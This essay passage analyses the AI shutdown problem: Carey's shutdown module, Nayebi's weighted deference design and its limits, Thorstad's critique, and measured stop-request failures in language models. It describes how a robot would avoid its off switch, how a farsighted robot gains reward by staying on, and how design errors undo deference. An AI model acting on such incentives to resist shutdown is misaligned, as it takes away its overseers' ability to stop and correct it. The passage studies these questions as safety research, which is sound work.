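An off switch works only if some part of the robot works. Carey concludes that this part should be a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify its code rigorously, and that it should still work if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere. The module must be able to override the robot's actions. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it.

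A hard-coded switch already provides the override. The robot's incentives are harder to get right because they depend on its reward, which may be wrong. In the detour game, the robot would always stay away from the switch, even though the switch would work perfectly.

Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets these requirements as an assistance game, but he doesn't describe one. Benavoli and colleagues wrote shutdown rules into such a game, which supports his remark by showing that the framework can at least express what he wants. But those rules apply to the robot's utility function, and a programmer could make a sign error there too.

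Adam Gleave, in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, as far as he knows, the researchers who proposed assistance games never believed that the games solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the researchers but a weaker defence of relying on uncertainty for shutdown, because, as Gleave also says, some methods are more fragile than others. Deference through uncertainty depends on everything in the robot's model that affects whether the action looks good, while a hard-coded switch depends only on a few lines of code and on the robot having no way around them.

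### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi tries to provide the missing incentive by rewarding deference directly. His robot maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. Deference is worth +1 if the robot waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. Switch access carries a penalty for any change in the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness is worth +1 if everything the robot tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
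4. Impact carries a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task is worth between −B and B.

With weights α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order, the design requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

where c, between −1 and 0, is the mildest penalty for an irreversible effect.

In Carey's game, the faulty robot's reward reaches 54, so B can be 54. If α₅ is 1 and c is −1, weights of 222, 112, 111 and 110 for the other four terms meet the conditions. Waiting instead of acting is worth 2 × 222 = 444 to the robot. The robot can gain nothing on switch access by acting, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. It could gain at most 108 on the task, 222 on truthfulness and 110 on impact. That total of 440 is less than 444, so the robot waits. The calculation uses only the size of the task reward, regardless of its sign.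 When the faulty robot proposes the risky action, the human can refuse.

The designer now has to get the deference term and the bound B right. A sign error in the deference term, which has the largest weight, would make the robot avoid waiting. If a misplaced decimal point let the task reward reach 540, exceeding B, a robot that expected a refusal would get more reward by acting than by waiting. The robot must also recognise what counts as waiting, and a robot like the one that confuses archiving with deleting might not.

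This design requires getting fewer things right than a prior over everything people want, and a programmer who controls the robot's code directly could check most of them. It is harder if the robot has to learn the terms from data. In his 2025 version, Nayebi called the design "implementable" and suggested ways to estimate each term for a language model, such as measuring deference by the model's probability of producing a stop token. He described the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, whose success depends on good data and evaluation. In the version published in February 2026, he is more cautious and states that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

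Nayebi contrasts his design with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. That method merges all norms into one learned score, which does not guarantee that obedience will outweigh the task when they conflict. His robot also maximises a single total, but the designer sets the weights in advance.

A robot that always waits for approval can still do harm. Nayebi proves that a robot can meet his conditions in one round and leave the human worse off on average, because an inattentive human may approve bad proposals. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutting down, given what they know, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. Deciding when to refuse is easy in Carey's game because the human knows θ. When people can't evaluate an action, they can still switch the robot off, but the design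 doesn't help them decide whether they should.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The proof requires three margins, which measure how comfortably the weights meet the conditions, to exceed

2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, while M is more than four times α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the robot values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

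A robot that looks further ahead may have a reason to stay on. Suppose it earns 222 for each round it waits, and none of this reward once it is off. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its future waiting is worth up to 222 × 9 = 1,998, more than the 444 it would lose by acting once without approval.

A reader raised a related concern in a comment on Nayebi's summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. The reader argued that a robot that ranks one goal strictly above the rest will in practice consider only that goal, unless it is certain how its actions affect that goal, so the design seems to need a robot that doesn't look far ahead. Nayebi replied that the safety terms test only a single step, so the robot can satisfy them without predicting the future, and that only the task requires it to look further ahead. The reader agreed, but thought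 the challenge would be to build an actual AI that is short-sighted in the right way. The robot in the proof adds up all five terms over future rounds, so it isn't short-sighted by design.

Nayebi also gives a reason to prefer Carey's small module. He proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions, although checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible. A designer who wants a guarantee without a time limit therefore has to restrict what needs checking, and a short piece of shutdown code is a natural choice.

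### How hard the problem is

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad questions whether shutdown is as hard as this work assumes. He considers agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and finds that the main arguments that it is difficult to build them to shut down on request all need substantial extra assumptions.

One of these arguments is a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth than drop it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad tells it to. A shutdown request similarly gives an agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which Thorstad describes as the lesson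 of assistance games. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. An agent would resist an emphatic request only if it were badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it, and Thorstad thinks anyone who expects such an agent needs to argue for it.

Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way even though it aims only at the human's reward. More emphatic requests would not change its mind, just as Alice's twenty refusals did not change Rob's. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the robot's hypotheses include the catastrophe and its model of the human connects the request to that catastrophe. An agent that objected to defying requests as such would need neither, but its designer would have to give it that preference and make it strong enough.

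Carey calls such errors realistic, but he assumes the 10% figure, so his game doesn't establish how likely the confusion is. Shutdown tests on language models can't supply a better figure. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests to stop, depending on the set of tasks. Those models weren't built to solve assistance games, so the results don't test the off-switch theorem.

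The error rate determines how much effort a designer should put into making the switch reliable. If a share q of robots has the wrong sign, Carey's game is worth 1.5 − 25.5q without a working switch and 1.5 − 0.5q with one. The switch therefore adds 25q, or 2.5 at an error rate of 10% and 0.25 at 1%. At error rates below about 6%, people gain from the robot on average even without a working switch. These figures assume a worst case of −50. If the worst case were −5,000, the switch would be worth 25 even at an error rate of 1%.

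Thorstad calls the performance that people give up for safety a "safety tax". His example is a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small grid world, an agent can press a button to extend the game and collect more coins, but an agent trained this way chooses at random between the short and long games. The more coins the long game offers, the more coins the agent misses on average.

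The designs that keep a switch working also have different drawbacks. With a hard-coded switch, people lose out only when they press it by mistake and stop an action that would have benefited them. Nayebi's robot has to wait for approval before every action, including the many that nobody would want to stop.
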